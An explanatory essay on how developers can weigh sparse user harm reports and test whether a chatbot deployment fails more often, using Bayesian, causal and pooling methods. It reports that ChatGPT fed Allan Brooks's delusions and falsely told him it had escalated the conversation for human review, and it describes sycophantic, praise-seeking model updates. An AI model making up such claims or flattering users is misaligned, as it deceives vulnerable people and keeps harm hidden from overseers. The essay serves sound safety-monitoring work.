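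The 94% figure is not an estimate for chatbots, and Dubrall and colleagues suspect that the old figures no longer hold even for drugs. Most of the research concerns doctors and other professionals, but no professional stands between a chatbot and its user. Unlike most side effects, a harmful conversation may not feel bad. Sharma and colleagues looked for Claude.ai users who had come to believe something false with the model's encouragement and then acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of those they found still held the belief at the end of the conversation, so they had no reason to complain.

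In other ways, AI developers are better off than drug regulators. A rating takes one click, and the company may have a transcript of everything the model wrote, whereas nobody has a full record of what a drug does inside a patient. Still, experience in medicine shows that people can leave most serious harms unreported and that the probability of reporting can differ more than tenfold between settings, so harm reports alone are not enough to compare A and C.

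### Who rates a chatbot

The best figures for chatbots concern ratings, which are rare even though they are much easier to give than a report of serious harm. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google software developers using the company's internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns, and only 2% of their conversations contained a rating. Based on the developers' wording, a language model classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. Its labels matched human judgement only three times in four, but annoyed messages were clearly far more common than ratings.

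Satisfied users give feedback even less often. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that only 1.25% of user messages in the conversations it analysed gave positive feedback, because people often leave once they have what they want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. An office assistant and a companion app would therefore receive praise at different rates even if they were equally good.

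The people who give feedback differ from those who don't. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to give a thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Among the 152 who had written comments, concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the listed motives, and only 11.2% had ever heard back from OpenAI. Those who had given no feedback most often said they hadn't known they could. The sample was young, mostly male and not representative, and ChatGPT was six months old at the time. But if the same pattern still holds, the developer hears least from occasional users.

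Who reports and what they complain about may also change over time. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that potentially distorting conversations became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They could not tell whether the conversations had changed or only the people who rated them. As models improve, for instance, fewer people complain about simple mistakes, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more frequent.

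Rating buttons may be least suited to the most serious cases. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. Where a form listed options, they always covered quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes harm or bias. The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to show how they would report imagined problems. When the problem seemed serious, some skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they thought were just for voting, and searched the menus for a way to report it. Others expected, or at least wanted, to be able to tell the chatbot itself.

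### The Allan Brooks case

In the spring of 2025, over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Brooks did tell the chatbot about the problem. With his permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

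When Brooks realised what had happened, he wrote to ChatGPT that someone needed to report this to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT answered that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks doubted this and pressed the point, ChatGPT claimed that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

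ChatGPT had made all this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it can't send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether an automatic system has flagged one. Another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had also believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm, offered the full transcripts and said he feared for other users. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He protested that this was a serious report and asked for it to go to the safety or legal team. Support replied with a general note about chatbots making mistakes and suggested he give bad answers a thumbs down. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and again got no response to the details.

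So this report failed twice, first in the conversation and then at the company. The first failure is harder to fit into the formula, which has separate terms for the failure rate and the reporting probability. The model's readiness to tell Brooks what he wanted to hear affected both, because the model fed his delusions and then told him that help was on the way. A less suspicious user would have stopped trying to report it at that point. If other models behave like this, the reporting probability could be lowest in the conversations that go most wrong.

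A support worker might understandably not take a message like Brooks's seriously, since he reported that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and alert the National Security Agency. A true report about a model that reinforces delusions will often sound delusional, so a company that judges reports by how sensible they sound will tend to dismiss the ones it most needs to read.

### What C's reports are worth

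Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the reports that do arrive. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In the invented example, let hypothesis G be that C fails seriously in 0.5% of its conversations and that users report a tenth of those failures. The alternative, N, is that C has no such failures and that all its harm reports are false. A false report misdescribes what happened or wrongly blames the model. Some reports can also be false under G.

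Both hypotheses are only about C, so the 1,995 benign reports from A and B are equally probable under G and N. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no number of such reports would change the odds.

C's own benign reports count for slightly more. Suppose they describe five randomly chosen conversations, all of which went well. The probability of this is 1 under N and 0.995⁵, or about 0.975, under G, so the five reports together lower the odds on G by about 2.5%.

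Even that gives benign reports too much weight, because the conversations were not picked at random. People send benign reports when they are happy. If failed conversations never produce benign reports, every benign report comes from a good conversation under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is again very close to 1.

Praise could even count in favour of G. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received a larger share of thumbs up than average, while those in which users regretted acting on the model's advice received a much smaller share. If C's failures led users to adopt false beliefs, and users praised those conversations twice as often as good ones, five benign reports would raise the odds on G by about 2.5%. Han and colleagues found that praise can rise while quality falls. They trained a version of Meta's model to attract more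 hearts, and in a live test it got 28% more, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When they pushed this training too far, the model began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

The three harm reports are another matter. Under G, C should produce 5,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 2.5 true reports a month, plus whatever false ones arrive. Under N, there are only the false ones. When many people each have a small, independent chance of reporting, the number of reports roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is μ, the probability of getting exactly k reports is

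μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

Write m for the expected number of false reports, so that μ is 2.5 + m under G and m under N. Dividing one probability by the other for k = 3 gives

likelihood ratio = ((2.5 + m) / m)³ × e^(−2.5)

With 100 false reports per million conversations, m is 0.5 and the ratio is 6³ × 0.082, or about 18. The ratio is very different at other false-report rates.

| False reports per million conversations | Reports expected in C under N | Reports expected in C under G | Likelihood ratio of three harm reports |
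|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 2.505 | about 10 million |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.55 | about 11,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3 | about 18 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 7.5 | about 0.3 |

A developer who gave G a 1% chance beforehand should now give it about 15% if the ratio is 18, and more than 99.99% if it's 10 million. In the last row, the reports are evidence against G, because the developer should expect five false reports anyway.

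It would take about 570 randomly chosen conversations from C, all found to be fine, to offset even the ratio of 18.

The numbers in G make it look slightly better than it should, though. They predict 2.5 true reports, which is suspiciously close to the three that came. If C failed in 0.05% of conversations instead, the ratio of 18 would fall to about 2.6. Choosing the failure rate after seeing the reports overstates how well that rate predicted them.

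### What A and B contribute

It therefore matters a great deal whether the false-report rate is closer to 1 or 100 per million conversations, and the absence of harm reports from A and B helps narrow it down. If people sent false reports at the same rate of 100 per million everywhere, the 995,000 conversations in A and B should have produced about 100 harm reports, and the chance of receiving none would be less than 1 in 10⁴³. At 10 per million, the developer should have received about ten, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 21,000. At 1 per million, it should have received about one, and the chance of none would be about 37%.

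If the false-report rate is the same in every deployment, it must therefore be low, and the three reports are very strong evidence for G. This inference depends on how many conversations A and B had and how many harm reports came from them, and little on how satisfied their users were. The benign reports are useful mainly as a sign that feedback from A and B gets through at all, since an absence of harm reports would mean nothing if the form were broken. The sign is imperfect because, as Frik and colleagues found, people with something serious to report may not use the thumbs buttons.

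A good reply to this argument is that false reports may be specific to C. Someone attached to a companion may blame it for a breakdown that had other causes, or may be angry about an update. A parent who finds a few alarming lines may not realise that they came from a role-play. Hardly anyone has such reasons to complain about an office assistant. If C's false-report rate is 100 per million and the rate in A and B is close to zero, the lack of reports from A and B is what one would expect, and the likelihood ratio drops back to 18.

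The reply can be taken too far. If the false-report rate in C were 600 per million, the expected number of reports would be exactly three, and the ratio would fall to about 0.5. But someone who chooses 600 because three reports came in has fitted the rate to the evidence, just as G's supporters may have done with the failure rate.

A developer who isn't sure can average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that C's false-report rate is 1 per million and a 10% chance that it's 100. It might expect a likelihood ratio of around 9 million, nine-tenths of the way to the larger figure. The correct procedure is to average the probability of three reports under each hypothesis first and divide afterwards:

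| | If the rate is 1 per million (90%) | If the rate is 100 per million (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of three reports under G | 0.214 | 0.224 | 0.215 |
| Probability of three reports under N | 0.00000002 | 0.0126 | 0.00126 |

The ratio of the averages is about 170. Under N, three reports are so improbable at the lower rate that nearly all the probability comes from the higher rate. A 10% doubt about C's users is enough to reduce the evidence from 10,000,000:1 to 170:1.

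The developer can reduce that doubt by checking old complaints against the transcripts, if it still has them, and counting how many were wrong. C has about 60,000 conversations a year, so a false-report rate of 100 per million would produce about six false harm reports a year, while a rate of 1 per million would almost certainly produce none.

It can also check the three reports, if they contain enough detail. Drug regulators often lack that detail. Aung and colleagues cite a Brazilian study in which only 4.4% of 999 reports were complete enough to judge the cause, although a Japanese study rated 75.6% of more than 8,000 reports as well documented. About 15% of reports from medical institutions in Japan omitted the time between taking the drug and the start of the reaction. For a chatbot, the equivalent details would be the transcript, the date, the model version and whatever was in the model's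 memory. Once a transcript confirms that the model did what the user described, the general rate of false reports matters much less for that case. The transcript alone may not settle whether the model's behaviour caused the harm.

### When several reports are really one

The calculation so far assumes that the three reports are independent, meaning that once the developer knows whether G is true, receiving one report doesn't make another more likely. If all three describe the same incident, they amount to one piece of evidence.

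| Separate incidents behind the three reports | Likelihood ratio at 1 false report per million | Likelihood ratio at 100 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Three | about 10 million | about 18 |
| Two | about 21,000 | about 3 |
| One | about 41 | about 0.5 |

With one incident and the higher false-report rate, the evidence tips slightly against G, which led the developer to expect three.

People can file duplicate reports without meaning to mislead anyone. A user might fill in the form, hear nothing and then write to support. A person's sister and therapist might each report what happened to them. Dubrall and colleagues could not identify or remove repeat reports about the same patient from the German data, even though the German reporting system is much older and more formal than anything most AI companies have.

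Three reports from one person can also be true accounts of three different conversations. In an app with long-term memory, one stored note might cause the same failure every time that person opens the app. The developer would then have good evidence of a fault in one account but little about how many others have it. To estimate that number, the developer should measure exposure in users instead of conversations.

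Publicity is harder to deal with because it prompts separate people to report at the same time, and their reports are not copies of each other. Suppose a newspaper article about companion apps raises the share of C's true failures that users report from 10% to 30%, and also raises the false-report rate from 1 to 100 per million. G now predicts eight reports and N predicts 0.5. Three reports would favour G by only about two to one, whereas in a month without the article they would have favoured G by millions to one. The ratio is lower partly because false reports have become more common and partly because three is well below the eight that G now predicts.

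The developer should record the order in which reports arrive, because one that arrived before any press coverage can't be a reaction to it. The developer should also group reports by the person harmed and the conversation they describe, and count the groups. It should still keep the duplicates, because a therapist's report may contain dates that a sister's report about the same person left out.

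## Testing whether deployments really differ

Suppose the three harm reports describe three separate incidents. C, the companion app, might still be no worse than A and B, and all three reports might have come from it by chance. If harm reports came from each product in proportion to its traffic, each report would have a 0.5% chance of coming from C. The chance that all three did would be 0.005³, or 1 in 8 million.

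That overstates the evidence, because nobody singled out C beforehand. The developer would have been just as struck by three reports from Portugal, or from one version of the Android app. If it could have noticed a cluster in any of 200 slices of traffic the size of C, the chance that all three reports fall into the same one is at most 200 × 0.005³, or 1 in 40,000. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence*, make the same point with a California couple who won two lotteries on the same day. One estimate put the odds at 1 in 26 trillion, but so many people play lotteries that nobody seriously took the wins as proof of fraud.

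C's users may also report harm more readily than other people. Suppose they do so 20 times as readily, which is close to the gap between the Canadian and Australian figures for severe skin reactions. C would supply about 9% of all harm reports even if it failed no more often than A and B, and the chance that all three came from C would be about 1 in 1,300. Multiplying this by 200 as well would give 15%, which overstates the chance because 200 separate slices can't each supply 9% of the reports. If C is the only slice whose users report so readily and the slices don't overlap, the chance that all three reports come from any one slice is still about 1 in 1,300. C's users would have to report about 116 times as readily as everyone else to raise that chance to 1 in 20.

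Next month's reports will avoid the problem of hindsight if the developer decides to check C before they arrive. If harm reports arrive at 3 per million conversations everywhere, C has only a 1.5% chance of producing even one. If C's users report 20 times as readily, that chance is about 24%, so one new report would not be surprising, but two would be (a 3% chance).

### What the nurse trials got wrong

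Courts have relied on calculations like these, with bad results. The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk went to prison for murdering patients after a statistical adviser told the court that the probability of her being present at so many medical emergencies was 1 in 342 million. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) reworked the numbers in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*. De Berk had worked 201 of 1,734 shifts, and 14 of the 27 incidents happened during them. The adviser had wrongly multiplied probabilities from separate wards. His method gives 1 in 3.8 million on the combined data.

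It also assumes that an incident is equally likely in every shift, regardless of which nurse is on duty. But nurses differ, for instance in how readily they call a doctor, and an "incident" starts with that call. When Gill and colleagues let the incident rate vary between nurses, with many below the average and a few well above it, the probability rose to 1 in 49. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

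The same correction makes much less difference to C. At 3 reports per million conversations, C should produce 0.015 reports a month. The chance of three or more is 1 in 1.8 million if every deployment has the same rate, and about 1 in 310,000 if rates vary between deployments as they did between nurses in that model. An ordinary reason for having more emergencies would clear a nurse of wrongdoing, but an app that fails more often needs fixing even if the reason is ordinary.

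The rival explanations also differ in how plausible they are to begin with. Green and colleagues estimate that there are perhaps a dozen proven cases a year of health professionals murdering patients, out of many millions of professionals, so a remarkable coincidence may be more likely than murder. Faults that affect only some of a model's users are far more common than such murders.

The danger of collecting evidence with a suspect in mind does carry over. In de Berk's case, investigators discarded incidents outside her shifts, and much of the data came from the memories of people who knew whom the police suspected. A developer who searches C's support inbox for harm and only skims A's will find more harm in C. Green and colleagues recommend hiding the suspect's identity from the people who classify the evidence. The developer could strip product names from old complaints in all three inboxes,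 where possible, and have someone sort them using one written definition of serious harm.

### Average and conditional effects

Even if luck can't explain the three reports, C itself may not be the cause. People who choose a companion app may be lonelier or more distressed than people who use an office assistant, and they might have had similar trouble with any chatbot. This is called *confounding*, where a third factor affects both who uses the product and what happens to them.

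Self-selection makes studies of heavy chatbot use hard to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, but participants decided how long to talk each day. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even allowing for how lonely they were at the start. Longer use may have caused the loneliness, or people who were getting lonelier may have talked more.

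Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Heavy users benefited no more than light users, though they presumably would have if heavy daily use caused much of the loneliness. People with older accounts did benefit more. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to companion apps.

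Statisticians describe what such experiments estimate in terms of *potential outcomes*. Each conversation has two, one with some change to the product and one without it. Y(1) is 1 if the conversation fails with the change and 0 if it doesn't, and Y(0) is defined the same way for the conversation without the change. The effect of the change on that conversation is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because only one of the two outcomes ever happens.

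But if conversations get the change at random, the two groups are alike on average in every other way. The difference between their failure rates then estimates the *average effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means the average over all conversations. The *conditional effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the average over only the conversations where X = x. X might be the deployment, the length of the conversation or the user's age. Effects are *heterogeneous* when they differ across values of X.

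An ordinary A/B test estimates the average effect of a new version by giving it to a random share of all users and comparing their results with everyone else's. Suppose that in the invented example, an update cuts the failure rate from 20 to 10 per million conversations in deployments A and B but raises it from 20 to 200 in C.

| Invented example | Failures a month before the update | Failures a month after it | Effect per million conversations |
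|---|---|---|---|
| A: office assistant | 18 | 9 | −10 |
| B: coding tool | 1.9 | 0.95 | −10 |
| C: companion app | 0.1 | 1 | +180 |
| All | 20 | about 11 | about −9 |

The average effect is a real improvement, with nine fewer failures a month, but C has become ten times worse. A developer who knew this could release the update in A and B only and avoid nearly one more failure a month.

An A/B test would probably not reveal it. If half of each product's conversations got the update for a month, C would have 2,500 conversations in each group. The developer should expect 0.05 failures in the old version and 0.5 in the new one. About 61% of the time, the new version would have no failures in C, so even someone who looked at C separately would see nothing wrong. The test would have to run for ten months before the developer could expect five failures in C from the new version.

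A test can also measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and aggregate measures such as thumbs up, side-by-side preferences and usage looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive signals, which it later called the wrong decision. Its release process had no measure of flattery. Splitting the results by product might not have revealed the problem, because the update made the model more flattering in general.

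Random assignment also protects against mistaking a good update for a bad one. Suppose a different update halves failures everywhere, from 10 to 5 per million in A and B and from 600 to 300 in C, but users decide whether to install it. The new version handles 80% of C's conversations and only 10% of A's and B's. Its overall failure rate is then about 16 per million, compared with 11 for the old version. The update looks harmful because a much larger share of its traffic comes from C. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

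Whether that update's effect differs between products depends on how one measures it. The update halves the failure rate in every product, but it prevents 300 failures per million conversations in C and only 5 in A. To decide where to install it first, a developer needs to compare the number of failures prevented.

Sometimes an experiment shows harm among users whom nobody could have identified as a group beforehand. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an open model on weekdays for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. On average, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the relationship-avoiding ones. But for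 every 23 people assigned to a relationship-seeking version, about one more showed a worrying pattern, in which people came to like the AI less over time but were sadder when conversations ended. When people were assigned both a relationship-seeking version and emotional conversations, about one more in every 11 showed this pattern, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding version.

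That pattern is an early sign of possible dependence, not a diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues measured it separately from health, so it doesn't contradict the average of zero. The experiment also can't identify the extra person, because some of the people with the pattern would have developed it with any version, and nobody can tell them apart from the rest.

### Comparing groups within a trial

Developers and researchers more often compare groups they can name. Otis, Clarke and colleagues' *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024) describes a field experiment in which 640 Kenyan small-business owners received either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or an ordinary business guide. The owners reported their revenue and profits before and afterwards. On average, the adviser made no clear difference (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16).

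The researchers had said in advance that they would also compare owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median with those doing better. The weaker businesses lost about 8% and the stronger ones gained about 15%. Only the loss was statistically significant, but the gain's confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38 standard deviations, so the true gain could easily have been larger than the loss. These results therefore don't show that the adviser harmed one group and did nothing for the other.

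The right check is an *interaction test*, which shows whether the difference between the two effects is larger than chance would explain. Here the difference was 0.27 standard deviations (p = 0.013), so a gap at least that large would appear about 1.3% of the time if the adviser affected both groups equally. Otis and colleagues had also planned to compare men with women, and owners who had used ChatGPT with those who hadn't, and found no difference in either case. They did not correct for making several comparisons, but multiplying 0.013 by three gives 0.039, so the result remains significant at the usual 0.05 level after a simple correction for these three tests.

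The reason for the difference is much less certain. The 2024 working paper suggests that weaker businesses asked about harder problems. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in *Management Science*, attributes the difference to which advice the owners chose to follow, not to their questions or the AI's answers. The researchers could randomly assign the adviser but not the strength of the businesses. Likewise, a developer who found that an update harms C's users more than A's would not know whether C's memory, its instructions or its users were responsible. To test the memory, the developer would have to switch it off for a random half of C's conversations.

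Looking at more groups produces more false alarms. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a therapy chatbot, group therapy or a waiting list. Compared with the waiting list, the chatbot reduced anxiety by 2.9 points on a 21-point scale among the loneliest students and by 1.1 points among the least lonely. The researchers tested four traits against five outcomes, for a total of 20 tests. If none of the traits mattered, about one of these tests should still come out below p = 0.05 by chance.

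Six of the 20 tests gave p-values below 0.05. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0025. Only two results pass, and both show that loneliness increased the chatbot's benefit, one for anxiety and the other for depression. This correction is probably too strict here, because the traits and outcomes overlap. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is milder and limits the expected share of false alarms among a study's reported findings. Zhao and colleagues used it for some of their results.

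Lonely people benefited most from the chatbot in this trial, although one might have expected them to do worst, so guesses about which group is at risk can be wrong. However, the trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders, and clinicians reviewed conversations that the software flagged as showing acute distress. C might have neither safeguard. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), another randomised trial of a wellbeing chatbot for students, found no significant differences by demographic group or initial mental health after correcting for multiple comparisons.

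A result like that may only mean that the trial was too small. If a trial splits its participants into two equal groups, the estimate for each group has twice the variance of the estimate for everyone. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many people, and it takes far more when one group is only 0.5% of the traffic.

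A developer should therefore choose a few comparisons before a test begins, based on known ways that failures arise. Long-term memory, resumed sessions and signs of distress would be sensible choices for C. The developer can still explore other groups afterwards, but should treat any findings as hypotheses for the next test.

### Searching for groups automatically

The model may misbehave for a group of users nobody has thought to check, such as people with over a month of stored memories who write late at night. Researchers can use causal forests to search for such combinations of traits without testing each by hand.

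A single tree divides users by their recorded characteristics, such as whether they have stored memories. At each step, it chooses the split that makes the treatment effects in the resulting groups differ most. To keep chance differences from exaggerating the effects, the method uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects within the final groups. A forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2015) proved that, under certain assumptions, such a forest gives valid confidence intervals for the effect on people with given characteristics.

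One assumption is *unconfoundedness*, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is as good as random. An A/B test guarantees this, but letting people choose between A and C does not. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) describes a version for people who chose their own treatment. It first predicts each person's outcome and choice of treatment from their characteristics, then looks for differences in the treatment's effect in what those predictions leave unexplained. This can correct for loneliness only if the developer has measured it. A forest also can't split on a feature that nobody recorded, so it would miss a trigger like the coding template in the conditional misalignment experiments unless someone had logged it.

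For rare failures, the bigger obstacle is the amount of data. At 20 failures per million conversations, a group with 1,000 conversations in each half of the test would average 0.02 failures per half. To expect even ten failures in each half, the developer would need a million conversations from that one group, which is as many as it gets from all users in a month. A forest would be more useful for behavior that can be scored in every conversation, such as how much the model flatters the user. Several thousand scored conversations might show where flattery is increasing, although the developer would still have to find out whether flattery leads to serious harm.

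### How much C should borrow from A and B

The developer still needs to estimate C's rate of reported harm while it waits for a proper experiment. C's own rate of 600 per million is based on only three reports, while the pooled rate of 3 per million doesn't account for how C differs from the other deployments. *Partial pooling* gives an estimate between the two.

Small groups produce extreme rates by chance. Imagine 200 deployments with 5,000 conversations each a month, all with the same true rate of 3 reports per million. In a typical month, three deployments would have one report each and the other 197 none. Those three would appear to have rates of 200 per million, or 67 times the true rate. A safety team that ranked deployments by their raw rates would investigate those three, and the next month it would probably investigate three others.

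In the usual model for counts like these, each deployment has its own underlying rate, and the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution around the rate multiplied by the number of conversations. The rates themselves vary between deployments according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. This *prior* distribution has two settings, a and b, and works as if the developer had already seen a reports in b conversations from each deployment. After k actual reports in n conversations, the estimated rate is

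(a + k) / (b + n)

The ratio a/b is the average rate across deployments, and b controls how strongly the model pulls each deployment's estimated rate towards that average. Both priors in this table have an average of 3 per million.

| Reported harms per million | No pooling | Weak prior: 0.003 reports in 1,000 conversations | Strong prior: 0.3 reports in 100,000 conversations | Complete pooling |
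|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: office assistant | 0 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 3 |
| B: coding tool | 0 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C: companion app | 600 | about 500 | about 31 | 3 |

The estimate for C is 3.003/6,000, or about 500 per million, with the weak prior and 3.3/105,000, or about 31 per million, with the strong one. C's own data get 83% of the weight in the first case and 5% in the second. The estimate from the same three reports therefore depends heavily on how strong a prior the developer chose.

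Using the strong prior means assuming that deployments are much alike. Under that assumption, a true rate of 600 per million is practically impossible, and it would take a great many reports from C to overcome the prior. This is reasonable for failures that arise everywhere from the same general weakness, but it's a bad assumption for a context-gated failure, because most deployments would have a rate close to zero, a few would have very high rates, and hardly any would be near the average. Pooling would also hide the problem most in small deployments, which may be the newest and least tested.

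The data can help choose between the priors. The reports from A, B and C are about 85 times as probable under the weak prior as under the strong one. But with only three deployments, this ratio comes mostly from C's three reports, so using it to choose a prior mostly counts those reports twice. A developer with hundreds of deployments could estimate how much they really vary.

Drug regulators face the same difficulty when they screen voluntary reports for side effects, since most combinations of a drug and a symptom are coincidences and only a few are real side effects. One of their standard tools, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, compares the number of reports for each combination with the number expected if the drug and symptom were unrelated. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) describes the tool's prior as a mixture of two gamma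 distributions. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) explains that one distribution represents the many ordinary combinations, where the ratio of reported to expected counts is about 1, and the other represents the rare real signals.

The developer could do the same. Suppose it believes that 98% of deployments follow the strong prior and that the other 2% have a context-gated failure, for which it uses a prior worth 1 report in 2,000 conversations. One report from C would give a raw rate of 200 per million, which would be reduced to an estimate of about 75. Three reports would give a raw rate of 600, which would be reduced only to about 567. A single report is probably still the kind of fluke that makes small groups look bad, but three are very hard to explain that way. The 2% is a guess, but even if only 1 deployment in 1,000 had such a failure,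 the estimate after three reports would still be about 500.

Other statisticians have designed priors with the same aim. *Inference on High-Dimensional Sparse Count Data* (2015) deals with events very rare in most places and much more common in a few. *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (2019) says that a prior for such cases should have "tail-robustness", meaning that it leaves unusually large counts mostly unchanged. None of these methods corrects for differences in how readily people report.

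It also matters which deployments C borrows from. In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of pooling side-effect reports for 69 new drugs. They checked how many side effects each method flagged before the US regulator added them to the drugs' labels.

| Method | Real side effects flagged in time | Unrelated symptoms correctly left unflagged |
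|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 50.1% | 74.9% |
| Pooling with medically similar symptoms | 57.0% | 67.6% |

Pooling reports of similar symptoms found more of the real side effects, on average about five months sooner, but also raised more false alarms. Pooling within broad official categories did worse than pooling by similarity on both measures. In one case, a signal for meningitis got weaker because its category also included pneumonia and the common cold. Reports of bacterial and aseptic meningitis were more informative. Haguinet and colleagues also mixed in a vague prior so that the method would rely less on similar symptoms when their reports differed from the symptom's own.

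An office assistant is probably a poor comparison for C. Other companion apps, or other products with long-term memory, would be better ones. Using data from similar deployments could raise an estimate as well as lower it. If the developer launched a second companion app tomorrow, C's three reports would be a reason to expect trouble there before any of the new app's users had complained.

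## Bounding a rare failure rate from few or no cases

A second companion app would have no harm reports on its first day and probably none after its first hundred conversations. That wouldn't show that the app is safe, but a clean record does limit how high the failure rate could plausibly be, and a longer clean record sets a lower limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose the developer checks n conversations, each with the same probability p of a serious failure. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. At the usual 95% confidence level, the upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

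(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says its origin is unknown and medical journals were discussing it by 1975. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln(0.01) is about −4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula with an adjustable confidence level, since 95% may not suit every small study.

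The conversations must be a random sample of the traffic in question, and one failure must not make another more likely. Whoever checks them must be able to recognise a failure. The developer must also fix n in advance, because a tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get a clean run whatever the rate. When researchers found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly they looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. It also restricts the 3/n shortcut to samples of more than 30.

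In the invented example, suppose the developer draws 1,000 conversations at random from all three products and finds no serious failures. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the overall failure rate. But only one conversation in 200 comes from C, the companion app, so the sample will contain about five from C. That is too few for the rule of three, and the exact upper limit for C, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), is about 45%. If 40% of C's conversations failed, a random sample of five would still contain no failures about 8% of the time. There is also a one in eight chance that the sample contains two or fewer conversations from C, and with two the limit is 78%.

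To bring C's limit down to 0.3%, the developer needs 1,000 clean conversations from C itself. Getting them from pooled traffic would mean checking about 200,000 conversations. Even then, if C's true failure rate were 0.06%, the same as its rate of reported harm, 1,000 conversations would contain no failure 55% of the time, so a clean sample would not rule out that rate.

Nobody has checked A's 900,000 conversations, but its users sent no harm reports, so the rule limits A's rate of *reported* harm to about 3.3 per million. To limit the rate of actual failures, the developer has to divide by the probability that a user reports a failure. If users report 6% of serious failures, roughly the share for drug side effects, the limit is 3/0.06, or 50 serious failures a month in A. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, that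 is much better evidence than if 10% do.

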